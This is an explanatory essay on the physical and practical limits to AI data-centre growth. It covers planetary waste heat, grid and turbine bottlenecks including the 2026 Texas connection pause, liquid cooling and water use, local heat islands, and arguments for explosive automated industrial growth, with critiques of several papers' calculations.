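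The paper's simulation assumes that AI demand grows by 15% a year and other demand by 2%. Under these assumptions, solar panels cover the planet's land by about 2100, and fusion reactors use up the deuterium in the oceans by 2200, almost thirty years later than the paper's simple formula implies. The simulation tracks fuel and sunlight but not temperature, so its reactors keep extracting deuterium from seawater for decades after their heat would have boiled the oceans away.

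These dates mark when heat output reaches a given level, and with such fast growth the temperature would lag behind. At 15% annual growth, all past output equals only about seven years at the latest rate. By the time heat output was high enough to eventually boil the surface, the total heat released would be about 4.6 × 10^25 J, enough to warm the entire ocean by about 8 K if spread evenly. The surface would warm first and by more, and another 15 years of growth would supply almost ten times as much heat, so the ocean would not delay boiling for long.

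### A lethal limit 30 years after superintelligence

An economic version of the argument avoids the mistake about the starting point. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026), a discussion paper by an economist at RWTH Aachen University, considers what would happen if someone built an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Such a system could design its own successors and take over human work, so the whole economy might grow much faster; Naudé supposes 35% a year. Because the whole economy accelerates, the calculation can reasonably start from all of the world's energy use, which he puts at 18 TW.

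He multiplies the 35% by 0.9, the assumed correlation between economic and energy growth, to get energy growth of 31.5% a year. In his model, which has no feedbacks, heating the surface to 373 K takes about 220,000 TW. The natural logarithm of 220,000/18 is 9.41, and dividing that by 0.315 gives 30 years. The paper also gives a figure of 26 years, because in one step it writes the product of 0.35 and 0.9 as 0.35 instead of 0.315.

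A correlation is the wrong number to multiply by because it measures how closely two quantities move together, not how much one rises when the other rises by 1%. Energy use could be almost perfectly correlated with economic output while growing only half as fast. In that case it would grow by 17.5% a year, and the boiling point would be 54 years away.

Naudé acknowledges that Earth would become too hot for people long before the oceans boiled. At 31.5% growth, energy use would be high enough to cause 1 K of warming after 11 years and 12 K after 19. These dates depend on the growth rate, and Naudé assumes the 35% without showing how factories and power stations could multiply that fast. The argument that automated industry could do so is part of the view that physical limits leave room for explosive growth.

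The paper's estimate of about 400 years for an economy without superintelligence has smaller problems. Naudé calculates it from Murphy's 2.3% growth rate but later uses it for growth of 1.8%, which would take more than 500 years. He also says that growth powered entirely by renewable energy would boil the oceans in that time, although most renewable sources add far less heat than fusion or fission would.

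### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, Earth's capacity to absorb and shed heat will be the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades, ahead of data or capital. They warn that ecosystems may absorb stress up to a tipping point and then change abruptly. Their model includes a maximum rate of heat release, but they give no value for it, so the model can't be used to estimate when AI growth would reach that limit.

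In the sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) announce a "6.5-Year Countdown" to ecological collapse. They claim that the planet is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, which they treat as the critical threshold. They estimate that Earth has to gain 4.76 × 10^23 J to warm by 1 °C, so 0.3 °C takes 1.42 × 10^23 J. Earth currently absorbs 1.36 W per square metre more than it radiates, a surplus of 2.19 × 10^22 J a year. Dividing the energy needed for 0.3 °C of warming by this annual surplus gives 6.5 years.

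The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't involve AI. The surplus exists mainly because greenhouse gases trap infrared. The paper calls it "un-emitted waste heat", but almost all of it is retained sunlight. Humanity's waste heat comes to about 0.04 W per square metre, of which data centres contribute about 0.0001 W. At their present power, data centres would take about 80,000 years to add 1.42 × 10^23 J to the Earth, even if none of the heat escaped to space.

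Zhu and Zhu concede most of this. They say the countdown describes what would happen without AI, identify carbon emissions as the main cause of the imbalance, and call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". Yet they suggest that unrestrained AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. Shortening it that much would require an extra 200 to 430 TW of heat, averaged over the period. Data centres would have to release ten to twenty times as much heat as all human energy use does today, starting almost immediately.

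Both papers also argue that AI could reduce the heat produced elsewhere. They give the example of cargo ships, for which a modest amount of computing could find better routes and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. For now, such savings could exceed the heat from the computers, but they cannot exceed the energy that people would otherwise use. If AI eliminated all of today's other energy use, it would save about 20 TW, and data centres growing by 15% a year would use that much in 39 years.

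### Whether the growth rates can last

All the dates for when growing energy use would reach the limit depend on the assumption that a past or hypothetical growth rate will hold until then. Murphy does not expect it to, and writes in a passage quoted by Naudé that "other practicalities" will probably intervene before the hard limits do. Naudé calls it "heroic" to assume that clean growth can continue for very long. Mullan and Haqq-Misra warn that a constant rate may not hold for centuries, and Balbi and Lingam attach similar caveats to their results.

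Past data cannot show whether exponential growth will continue, because growth that later levels off also looks exponential at first. Mullan and Haqq-Misra show that world energy use since 1850 also fits a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Their example curve levels off at 63 TW, about three times today's use, and that much heat would warm the planet by only about 0.1 K. They chose that maximum arbitrarily, so the curve is not a forecast.

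Some long-running growth trends have already slowed. Do the Math's *Personal Energy Cubes* page includes an update to the chart of US energy use, made after a reader noticed an "obvious departure from exponential growth in recent decades". Von Hoerner's population forecasts fared worse than his heat forecast. In the historical data he used, the population's growth rate had risen as the population rose. Extending that pattern gave an infinite population in 2026, but the growth rate fell instead.

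Data centres would have to multiply their power use by about 10,700 to reach the level that would cause 1 K of warming. US energy use grew by more than that, increasing almost 30,000-fold from 1650 to 2009 at 2.9% a year. But that took more than three and a half centuries, during which the population grew from a few tens of thousands of colonists to 300 million. The evidence for 15% annual growth in data centres covers only five years, and the rate since 2015 is lower, at 12.7%. Growth of 15% a year would have to continue for another 62 years to reach the 1 K level.

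Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's growth before it reaches the heat ceiling. Electricity may become too expensive, chips and software may become more efficient, and developers may run out of human-written text for training, perhaps by 2032. They also expect the industry to shift from training models to running them, which takes less energy per task. This shift seems unlikely to slow growth much, because long chains of reasoning take far more energy than simple replies. Rising electricity costs are a stronger reason to expect a slowdown, since they follow directly from demand exceeding supply.

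The need to build new energy supply would strongly limit this growth. If data centres drew 590 TW and were still growing by 15% a year, they would need another 88 TW in the next year, more than four times the power humanity now gets from all sources. The world now adds about 0.1 TW of electricity generation a year for all purposes.

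## The view that electricity supply and local cooling bind first

On this view, the need to find electricity and cooling at a particular site limits computing long before the planet's heat balance does. Oracle is building a campus for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, reports that Oracle had delivered six of its eight buildings by September, which the research institute Epoch AI converts to 618 megawatts. That is about a millionth of the 590 TW of waste heat that would warm Earth by 1 K. But only about 110 campuses of Abilene's full size would use as much electricity as the main Texas grid has ever supplied at once.

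### Projected demand and proposed projects

In 2025, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected in its base case that data centres would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030. The agency's 2026 update projects 950 TWh. Spending has risen much faster than projected electricity use. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026. It left its projection nearly unchanged because shortages of equipment and grid connections have made very fast growth before 2030 less likely. It sees a chance of higher demand after 2030, once investment has eased the shortages.

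Developers have proposed far more capacity than the IEA expects them to build. In Texas, they and other large users have asked for 474 GW of grid connections. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). Even if every project in the Texas queue ran at full power, together they would produce less than a thousandth of the heat needed for 1 K of warming.

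### Waiting for equipment and connections

The IEA estimates that a data centre can be running two to three years after a company decides to build it, but the power system takes longer to expand. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, lists six bottlenecks on a timeline of two to six years. Four are in electricity supply: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. The other two are memory chips and advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to persist until at least the end of 2027, so some projects may have power before they have chips.

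Connecting a large user takes time because the grid has to serve everyone at the busiest hour of the year. The grid operator must work out whether existing lines and power stations could handle the extra load at that hour, and what to build if they could not. Data centres are unusually hard to plan for because their operators often request a bigger connection than they need at first, so planners do not know how much power a site will draw. AI servers can also change their demand by more than half of their rated power within a second. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, partly to smooth these swings.

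Some developers plan to avoid the wait by generating their own electricity from natural gas. Kauf counts 47 GW of such projects in the United States, most of them only proposals. According to the IEA, satellite images show land clearing or construction at about a fifth of the projects. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden swings in load, so it must build 30 to 70% more capacity than the computers require.

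These projects also compete with power companies for scarce turbines. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas will be a faster route for data centres at scale. It estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas could power data centres by 2030. That would still be substantial, since the agency expects data centres' average demand to grow by about 53 GW between 2025 and 2030.

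### The pause in Texas

Texas is the fastest-growing data-centre market in the United States, and in 2026 its government stopped approving new connections. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, had more than 1,800 projects waiting. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the 474 GW requested. The highest hourly demand the grid has met is 91 GW, on 22 July.

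On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection and told regulators to approve none until it was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists what developers had to disclose, including their financing, expected power and water use, and plans to limit noise. ERCOT also postponed "Batch Zero", a study of how much power the grid could offer the first group of large projects. On 21 September, Abbott also asked the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

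The permit freeze lasted about eight weeks. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint of a Texas Tribune story, reports that the agency resumed its reviews in November after the governor's office told it ERCOT had finished collecting information on how the projects affect communities. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. By then, Abbott had lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws.

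The audit was unfinished on 3 December, when KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) appeared. Developers of 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions. ERCOT had asked the developers of more than 400 projects to make their answers public, but only six had shown any willingness to do so. It planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present its findings to the state's utility regulators a week later.

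The 474 GW is a poor measure of how much computing the Texas grid is holding back. Kern quotes the chair of the state's utility commission, who said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Developers can ask for power at several sites and then build at one, so a 2025 state law makes them disclose duplicate requests. Holding a place in the queue has also been cheap. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) notes that most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter the study. That is $50 million for a gigawatt campus, compared with the billions its developer would spend on chips.

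The order also did not stop all construction. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026), projects may be exempt if they are in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region or if they generate all their own power. Kern finds that the projects going ahead tend to have a customer and their own electricity supply, such as an off-grid gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft.

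### Why power may not stop the buildout

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, 2025) disputes that electricity will hold AI back. It argues that the United States can probably supply what AI needs by combining gas, solar power and more flexible use of the existing grid. These options may cost more than ordinary grid power, but AI companies can afford them because electricity is a small part of what they spend on computing.

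A rough calculation shows that electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. A chip that draws 1 kW uses 8,760 kWh a year, which costs about $700 at 8 cents per kWh. If the chip costs $20,000 and lasts five years, the hardware costs $4,000 a year. Electricity is then about 15% of the total, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 15%. Including servers, networks and buildings would make electricity's share smaller. A company that can sell its computing at a profit would rather pay double for power than leave its chips idle.

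Solar panels with batteries are one way to get power sooner at a higher price. In a sunny place, panels produce about a fifth of their rated output on average, so 1 kW of steady demand needs about 5 kW of panels, plus about 18 kWh of batteries for the night. At illustrative installed prices of $1 per watt and $200 per kWh, the system costs $8,600. Spread over 20 years at 7% interest, that is about $810 a year, compared with $700 for grid power. The system would still need backup for cloudy weeks and short winter days, and a gigawatt campus would need room for 5 GW of panels.

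Flexible demand could let data centres use capacity that the grid already has. Operators build the grid for its busiest hours, so some lines and power stations are underused for the rest of the year. A data centre that agreed to run on batteries or generators during the busiest hours, or to do less work then, could connect without waiting for every upgrade. The IEA recommends offering faster connections in return, and the 2025 Texas law already requires large new users to accept being cut off in an emergency.

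Data centres need not raise electricity prices for other customers. Kauf compares prices and demand across American states, Europe and Asia between 2019 and 2024 and finds that growing demand did not necessarily raise the price per unit. New customers share a grid's fixed costs when it has spare capacity, but when supply is tight they can force expensive construction and push prices up. This is one reason communities resist data centres.

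The argument about cost is strongest over periods long enough for factories to expand. In the next few years, a company that offers double the price for a turbine may take it from another buyer without adding to the total supply.

### Telling a delay from a cap

Queues and backlogs limit how fast the power supply can grow, whereas the heat ceiling limits how large it can become. Manufacturers can end a turbine shortage by building more factories. Electricity would act as a cap only if developers with money and permission remained unable to get power for many years and high prices led to little new supply.

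So far the evidence points to a delay. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection, despite the queues. It might have grown faster without them. The surge in turbine orders shows that supply is short today, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to expand. The IEA's outlook also describes a delay, with bottlenecks before 2030 and possibly higher demand afterwards.

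World electricity supply is growing fast enough to meet the projected demand from data centres until 2030. Their demand is expected to rise by 53 GW over five years, or about 11 GW a year, which is roughly a tenth of the 0.1 TW that the world adds annually. If their electricity use kept growing by 14% a year while total generation grew by 3%, data centres would absorb all of the growth in world supply in about 2050, when they would be using 1.7 TW. To keep growing at that rate afterwards, they would have to take electricity from other users, or the world would have to build power stations faster. Their heat in 2050 would be only 0.3% of the amount needed to warm Earth by 1 K, or about 1% if all their electricity came from nuclear reactors.

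Political opposition to data centres could last longer than a shortage of equipment. The IEA reports growing resistance over electricity prices and environmental effects. Loudoun County, Virginia, the centre of the world's largest data centre cluster, voted to pause new applications, according to a September headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Local bans mostly move construction elsewhere, so they would limit the world's total only if they spread to most places with power available.

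### From the chip to the outside air

Cooling a data centre means carrying heat from the chips to the air outside. In most conventional data centres, fans blow cool air through the servers. Air cooling becomes difficult as operators pack more power into each rack, and new AI designs reach 130 kW per rack. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature, so builders of AI data centres are switching to liquid cooling.

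Usually, water or another coolant flows through a metal plate pressed against each chip. Pumps carry the warmed liquid to a heat exchanger, which transfers the heat to a second loop that runs outside the building, where fans blow air over the pipes. If the outside air is cool enough, the pumps and fans can provide all the cooling needed, which engineers call free cooling. If it is too warm, the operator has to run a chiller, a large refrigerator that moves heat from the coolant into hotter surroundings.

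The second law of thermodynamics sets the least work a chiller must do:

**W / Q = (T_out − T_cool) / T_cool**

W is the work, Q is the heat removed from the coolant, and T_out and T_cool are the temperatures of the surroundings and the coolant in kelvin. Keeping coolant at 20 °C (293 K) when it is 40 °C outside (313 K) takes at least 0.07 joules of work for every joule of heat removed. Real chillers need several times that, and the work they use also becomes heat. Warmer coolant reduces the temperature gap, and if the coolant is hotter than the outside air, heat flows out without a chiller.

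Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead by dividing a data centre's total power by the power its computers use. A PUE of 1.10 means 10 W of cooling, power conversion and lighting for every 100 W of computing. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid-cooled data centres using weather records from 57 cities. At typical settings, liquid cooling used 25 to 56% less energy than air cooling. With free cooling all year and very efficient electrical equipment, the PUE fell to 1.07 or 1.08, and designs now in development could reach 1.03 or 1.04.

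The coolant can be fairly warm. Zhang and colleagues found that dry coolers, which use only outside air, could work without a chiller for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone if the coolant entered the racks at 49 °C. Spraying the pipes with water lowered the required temperature to 33 °C. Among the individual cities, only Abu Dhabi needed warmer coolant, by one degree with or without the spray. Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware accepts water at up to 45 °C, which is warm enough for year-round dry cooling on about 77% of the world's land.

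Warmer coolant makes chips run hotter, so they leak more current and draw more power. In sprayed systems, total electricity use was lowest with coolant at 21 °C in San Francisco and 31 °C in Hong Kong. PUE was lowest at higher temperatures because the servers' extra power draw is counted as useful computing. An operator who chose the coolant temperature by PUE alone could therefore use more electricity than necessary.

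### Water or electricity

Evaporating water sheds heat effectively. Turning a litre of warm water into vapour takes about 2.4 million joules, so removing 1 kWh of heat by evaporation alone uses about 1.5 litres. A gigawatt campus would evaporate around 410 litres a second. Its fans would have to move more than 80,000 cubic metres of air a second to remove the same heat with dry air that warms by 10 °C. The vapour later condenses and releases its heat elsewhere in the atmosphere, so evaporation does not change the planet's heat balance.

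In the simulations, water use ranged from 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kWh of computing. It was lowest in cool places, where the air carries off much of the heat without evaporation, and highest in hot, dry ones. At these rates, a gigawatt of computing uses 9 to 63 million litres a day. Agriculture uses much more, but a town may not have that amount to spare. Zhang and colleagues cite Google's data centres at The Dalles, Oregon, which consumed 29% of the city's water in 2021.

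Saving water often took no extra electricity in the simulations. Dry cooling achieved a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature. However, the simulated evaporative systems ran their spray pumps continuously, even when the air was cool enough for fans alone, which raised their PUE. Operators can also save water by spraying only on hot days. Starting the sprays at an outside temperature of 30 °C instead of 1 °C cut median water use in the model by 98%, from 1.2 to 0.03 litres per kWh.

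Computers are harder to cool in hot, humid places because evaporation works poorly in moist air. Evaporation can cool a wet surface only to the "wet-bulb" temperature, which rises with humidity. When it is 35 °C outside, the wet-bulb temperature is about 19 °C at 20% relative humidity but about 30 °C at 70%. In a desert, an operator with enough water can spray pipes to cool the water inside them, even on a hot afternoon. On a tropical coast, the operator has to either run chillers or accept warm coolant, which makes the chips draw more power.

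Even so, climate has only a moderate effect on electricity use. Across all the simulated climates and coolant temperatures, PUE ranged from 1.07 to 1.19, so the worst combination used about 11% more electricity than the best for the same server power. Those figures assume modern liquid cooling and efficient electrical equipment, and many existing sites will have a higher PUE. But an extra 11% is less than one year's growth in data-centre demand, so a hot climate makes computing more expensive without limiting how much can be done.

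### Warming around data centres

Heat leaving the building warms the surrounding air. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure this warming, and one is much more reliable than the other.

Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used satellite measurements from 2004 to 2024 to study land surface temperatures around several thousand data centres outside dense cities. They found that when a data centre began operating, the land at its site was on average about 2 °C warmer than it had been over the preceding months or years, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. They also found a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away and some effect up to 10 km away. In total, 343 million people live within that distance of the sites. The preprint had not yet passed peer review when Fortune (2026) covered it.

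The blogger Andy Masley argues that the satellites mostly detected new buildings. Land surface temperature is the temperature of the surfaces visible from above, including roofs and car parks, which can be 20 °C or more hotter than grass on a sunny day. If surfaces 20 °C hotter replace grass across a tenth of a satellite pixel, the pixel's average rises by 2 °C even if the remaining grass and the air get no warmer. Other construction nearby could explain the weaker warming farther out. The study could have tested this explanation by comparing data centres with other new buildings, such as warehouses, but it did not.

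Masley also checks whether a data centre releases enough heat to cause the measured warming. A 100 MW data centre releases 12.5 W for each square metre of land within 1.6 km. Keeping an outdoor surface 1 °C warmer takes at least 10 W per square metre, so the 1.5 °C that the study found at that distance would take at least 15 W. The heat would be too little even if it all went into the ground, and most of it rises and blows away. He estimates that waste heat could account for 1 to 3% of the measured warming.

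For a typical site, the shortfall is far larger. The study's database lists more than 11,000 data centres, and dividing the world's data-centre power among them gives about 5 MW each. Spread over the land within 4.5 km of a site, that power comes to 0.08 W per square metre, less than a hundredth of what 1 °C of warming would require. The study also suggests that data centres could help explain why the Spanish region of Aragón has warmed by about 2 °C. By Masley's rule, warming Aragón's 47,700 square kilometres by 2 °C would take about 950 GW, or 17 times the power of all the world's data centres.

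The temperature rises abruptly in the month when a data centre starts operating, which is puzzling because construction should warm a site gradually. Masley acknowledges having no good explanation. Waste heat does not fit either, because operators usually add servers over months or years, yet the measured temperature stays flat after the jump. No site in the published range became cooler, which is also odd because weather alone makes some months colder than average.

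The other study measured air temperatures directly. A team led by David Sailor at Arizona State University compared readings upwind and downwind of data centres around Phoenix, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). Vehicles carrying sensors circled the sites at the same time, so normal warming and cooling over the day did not distort the comparison. The team studied four mainly air-cooled sites of 36 to 169 MW, according to Wiss' *Data Centers Are Raising Neighborhood Temperatures, New Research Shows* (2026). Construction Dive reports that the exhaust was 8 to 14 °C hotter than the air around the cooling equipment, and that neighbourhoods about 500 metres away were 0.7 to 2.2 °C warmer.

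These numbers are physically plausible. In a breeze of 3 metres per second, 100 MW of heat can warm a stream of air 300 metres wide and 90 metres deep by about 1 °C. The warming affects whichever neighbourhood is downwind at the time, so the yearly average at any one house would be smaller. The evidence is still thin, because four sites in one desert city cannot represent all climates. In Arizona PBS's *Debate around health impact of Phoenix data centers is heating up* (2026), Sailor calls the measurements "episodic, opportunistic". He expects further measurements under other weather conditions to show larger effects.

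A city also gives off heat from its cars, buildings and factories. A city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, each accounting for the world average energy use of 2.5 kW, releases 25 W per square metre, although some of that heat is released at distant power stations. The table compares this with data centres at several scales.

| Source of heat | Area over which it is averaged | W per m² |
|---|---|---|
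| Gigawatt campus | its own site, assumed to be 4 km² | 250 |
| City with 10,000 people per km² | the whole city | 25 |
| 100 MW data centre, Masley | land within 1.6 km | 12.5 |
| The Netherlands, all energy use in 2005 | the whole country | 4.2 |
| Gigawatt campus | land within 10 km | 3.2 |
| Average data centre (5 MW) | land within 4.5 km | 0.08 |
| All human energy use | Earth's surface | 0.04 |

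A gigawatt campus therefore releases about ten times as much heat per square metre as a dense city, but over a much smaller area. On-site gas generators that turned 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity would raise the heat released to 2.5 GW for each gigawatt of electricity. This heat matters to people living nearby, and 19 of the 21 large American AI data centres that Kauf lists as under construction are less than 65 km from a city of at least 100,000 people.

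Developers can reduce local warming by spacing data centres farther apart, so local warming limits the density of computing more than the total amount. But the space needed grows with the amount of computing. Computing that used 590 TW would have to be spread over 24 million square kilometres, about a sixth of Earth's land, to release no more heat per square metre than a dense city.

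## The view that physical limits leave room for explosive growth

One reason the electricity supply grows slowly is that people have to build it, and the number of workers hardly grows. If AI systems and robots could do the work, industry could build its own workforce and might expand far faster. Some researchers expect this and argue that Earth's physical limits are too far away to prevent it.

### How far away the limits are

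Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year or more, roughly ten times its usual rate. Investment can increase the number of machines but not the number of people, and AI that could replace workers would let investment expand the workforce too. They estimate that hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If an AI running on it did as much as an average American worker, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could pass 30% growth without any new inventions. More workers would also produce more ideas. An idea, unlike a building, can serve any number of people at once, as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out, so each new idea can raise output everywhere.

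One of the nine objections they consider is that physical limits would stop the growth early. They judge this "very unlikely" because people use only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even if each virtual worker accounted for as much energy use as a person does today, they see room to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They also suggest that physics would allow 10^40 FLOP a year on Earth, enough for 10^17 virtual workers.

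That amount of computing depends on large gains in efficiency. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, it would take about 180 times as much power as all the sunlight Earth intercepts. To fit within the 20 TW the world uses today, chips would have to be 1.6 million times more efficient than that, which is close to the likely limit set by the Landauer bound.

Another passage in the paper gives less room for energy growth because it puts sunlight at 4.4 × 10^16 W, a quarter of the correct figure, and energy use at 4 × 10^13 W, twice the correct figure. The sunlight error seems to come from multiplying the average over Earth's whole surface by the area of its disc. Correcting both numbers raises the ratio of sunlight to energy use from 1,100 to 8,700, which strengthens the argument. By the paper's estimate, land is scarcer than sunlight, since towns and other built-up areas already cover 1.5 million of 100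 million habitable square kilometres. The paper concludes that the economy could grow at least a hundredfold without using land or energy more efficiently. Growing a hundredfold would take about 18 years at 30% a year.

The comparison with sunlight applies only to a solar-powered economy. If the extra energy came from fusion or fission, a thirtyfold increase in energy use would produce enough waste heat to warm the Earth by 1 K. Energy use would grow that much in 13 years at 30% a year. A thousandfold increase would bring it to 20,000 TW, the lower estimate of what would trigger a runaway greenhouse effect. Waste heat would therefore not prevent explosive growth from starting, but could end it within a couple of decades.

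### How fast automated industry could grow

Proponents also argue that industry could cover this distance quickly. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides an "industrial explosion" into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and automated factories build more of themselves, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. Forethought's researchers roughly estimate that the first phase could raise physical output tenfold, and they expect the number of robots to double about once a year at first. One of their calculations uses American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce as much capital as it uses, and they think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

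Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses more detailed data, drawn from input-output tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machinery, and the makers of that machinery buy aluminium. Binder assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, exists and can operate robots. He then calculates from the tables how fast the whole system could grow if machines did all the work and all output went into building more capacity.

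He finds that physical output could double roughly every year with the production methods of 2017, or in under two years when construction time is included. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since there would be nobody to operate many more machines. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

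Even the one-year figure is for an economy already organised for growth, but today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder calculates that after AGI arrived, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

### Energy payback as a speed limit

An energy system has to produce the energy that goes into building the next one. Its energy payback time is how long this takes. If a solar panel takes 100 million joules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. A fleet of such panels cannot grow faster than

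**r = 1 / T**

where r is the continuous growth rate and T is the payback time. New panels start contributing as soon as they are running, so the fleet could double in 0.69 T, or about seven days in this example. It would grow that fast only if all its energy went into making panels and nothing else held up production.

The same reasoning applies to steel and machine tools, because steelworks contain steel and machine tools are used to make more machine tools. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the idea that once machines do the work, growth depends on how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. The table gives payback times calculated from the American data for an automated economy with today's mix of fuels and for one powered by solar electricity.

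| Sector | Payback, today's fuels | Payback, solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computers and chips | 10 days | 10 days |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

The doubling time for today's fuels is under a year because the calculation also assumes that factories run at emergency levels and don't need facilities for human staff.

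Payback times set an upper limit on the speed of growth, and the actual limit can be much lower. With today's fuels, the slowest sector in the table would allow a doubling in 28 days, but the whole economy needs seven months to double because every sector also has to supply the others. In the solar economy the gap is much smaller, with 13 months for the slowest sector and 17 for the whole economy, because building solar panels and their equipment takes so much energy that it limits growth in every other sector.

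### A solar power system built to last a year

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for decades. Panels don't need to last that long in a fleet that doubles every few months. Binder therefore designed a system to last only one year, with each part only as heavy as it needs to be.

The panel is a plastic film that machines unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes 4.1 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 W at a sunny site, so the film alone recovers the energy used to make it in about 28 hours.

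A solar power system with overnight storage and a 1,000 km transmission line takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. Cables, converters and pylons account for almost two-thirds of that energy, while the panels and batteries each account for less than a fifth. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, but their main ingredient takes almost no energy to produce.

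The energy payback time falls to 1.7 days without storage or transmission and rises to 28 days with a 3,000 km line. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making each material from natural raw materials. At that minimum, the 1,000 km system would have an energy payback time of 3.4 days. Industry is unlikely to reach it, since the best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum and have barely improved on that ratio for decades.

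A reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of battery storage is far too little for reliable solar power. The short-lived design has about twelve hours, judging by the energy needed to build its batteries. That would cover a night but not a cloudy week, when factories would have to slow down or draw power from distant panels.

### Adding the factories and the delays

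The 10.4-day figure excludes the energy used to build the factories. An aluminium smelting pot takes 2.6 trillion joules to build and uses 62 trillion joules a year to make aluminium, so building it takes about as much energy as running it for 16 days. This construction energy hardly matters over decades of use, but in an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average machine is less than three weeks old and has produced little over which to spread it.

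Faster growth therefore lengthens the payback time:

**T = T₀ + C / T**

T₀, the payback time without factories, is 10.4 days. C measures how much energy the factories take to build and is 154 days squared for this system. Solving the equation gives a payback time of 18.7 days and a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays slow growth further. Energy used to smelt copper today can't be used to make panels that could start producing tomorrow, and this loss is greater the faster the economy grows. Allowing for processing and construction time raises the doubling time from 13 to 16 days. Binder also tried designs with and without storage and long-distance transmission, and added up to twelve days of transport at every step of production. The doubling times stayed between about ten days and a month. With the amount of equipment that today's factories have, the doubling time was 32 days.

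Much of this rests on untested engineering estimates. Manufacturers do not yet make the layered perovskite cells at scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has run for only hundreds of hours. Binder used an AI model to help design the system, size the factories and estimate how long they would take to build. The order of magnitude of the result is more reliable than the specific number of days.

It also covers only energy. Robots, vehicles and computer chips need longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing, and Binder considers it plausible that they would limit growth more than energy would. When he made energy free in the model of today's industries, the economy's doubling time fell only from about seven months to five and a half. For the economy to double in weeks, the rest of industry, including chip factories, would need similar redesigns.

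### Whether materials would run out

The table compares the materials such a solar power system needs with known reserves, the deposits that miners could profitably extract now. The figures for 600 TW are scaled from Binder's estimates. Panels covering all land would deliver roughly 6,000 TW.

| Element | 100 TW (million tonnes) | 600 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 1.9 | 18 | at most 0.19 |
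| Iodine | 9.1 | 54 | 540 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 7.4 | 74 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 26 | 155 | 1,550 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 530 | 5,270 | 980 |
| Iron | 2,750 | 16,500 | 164,000 | 87,000 |

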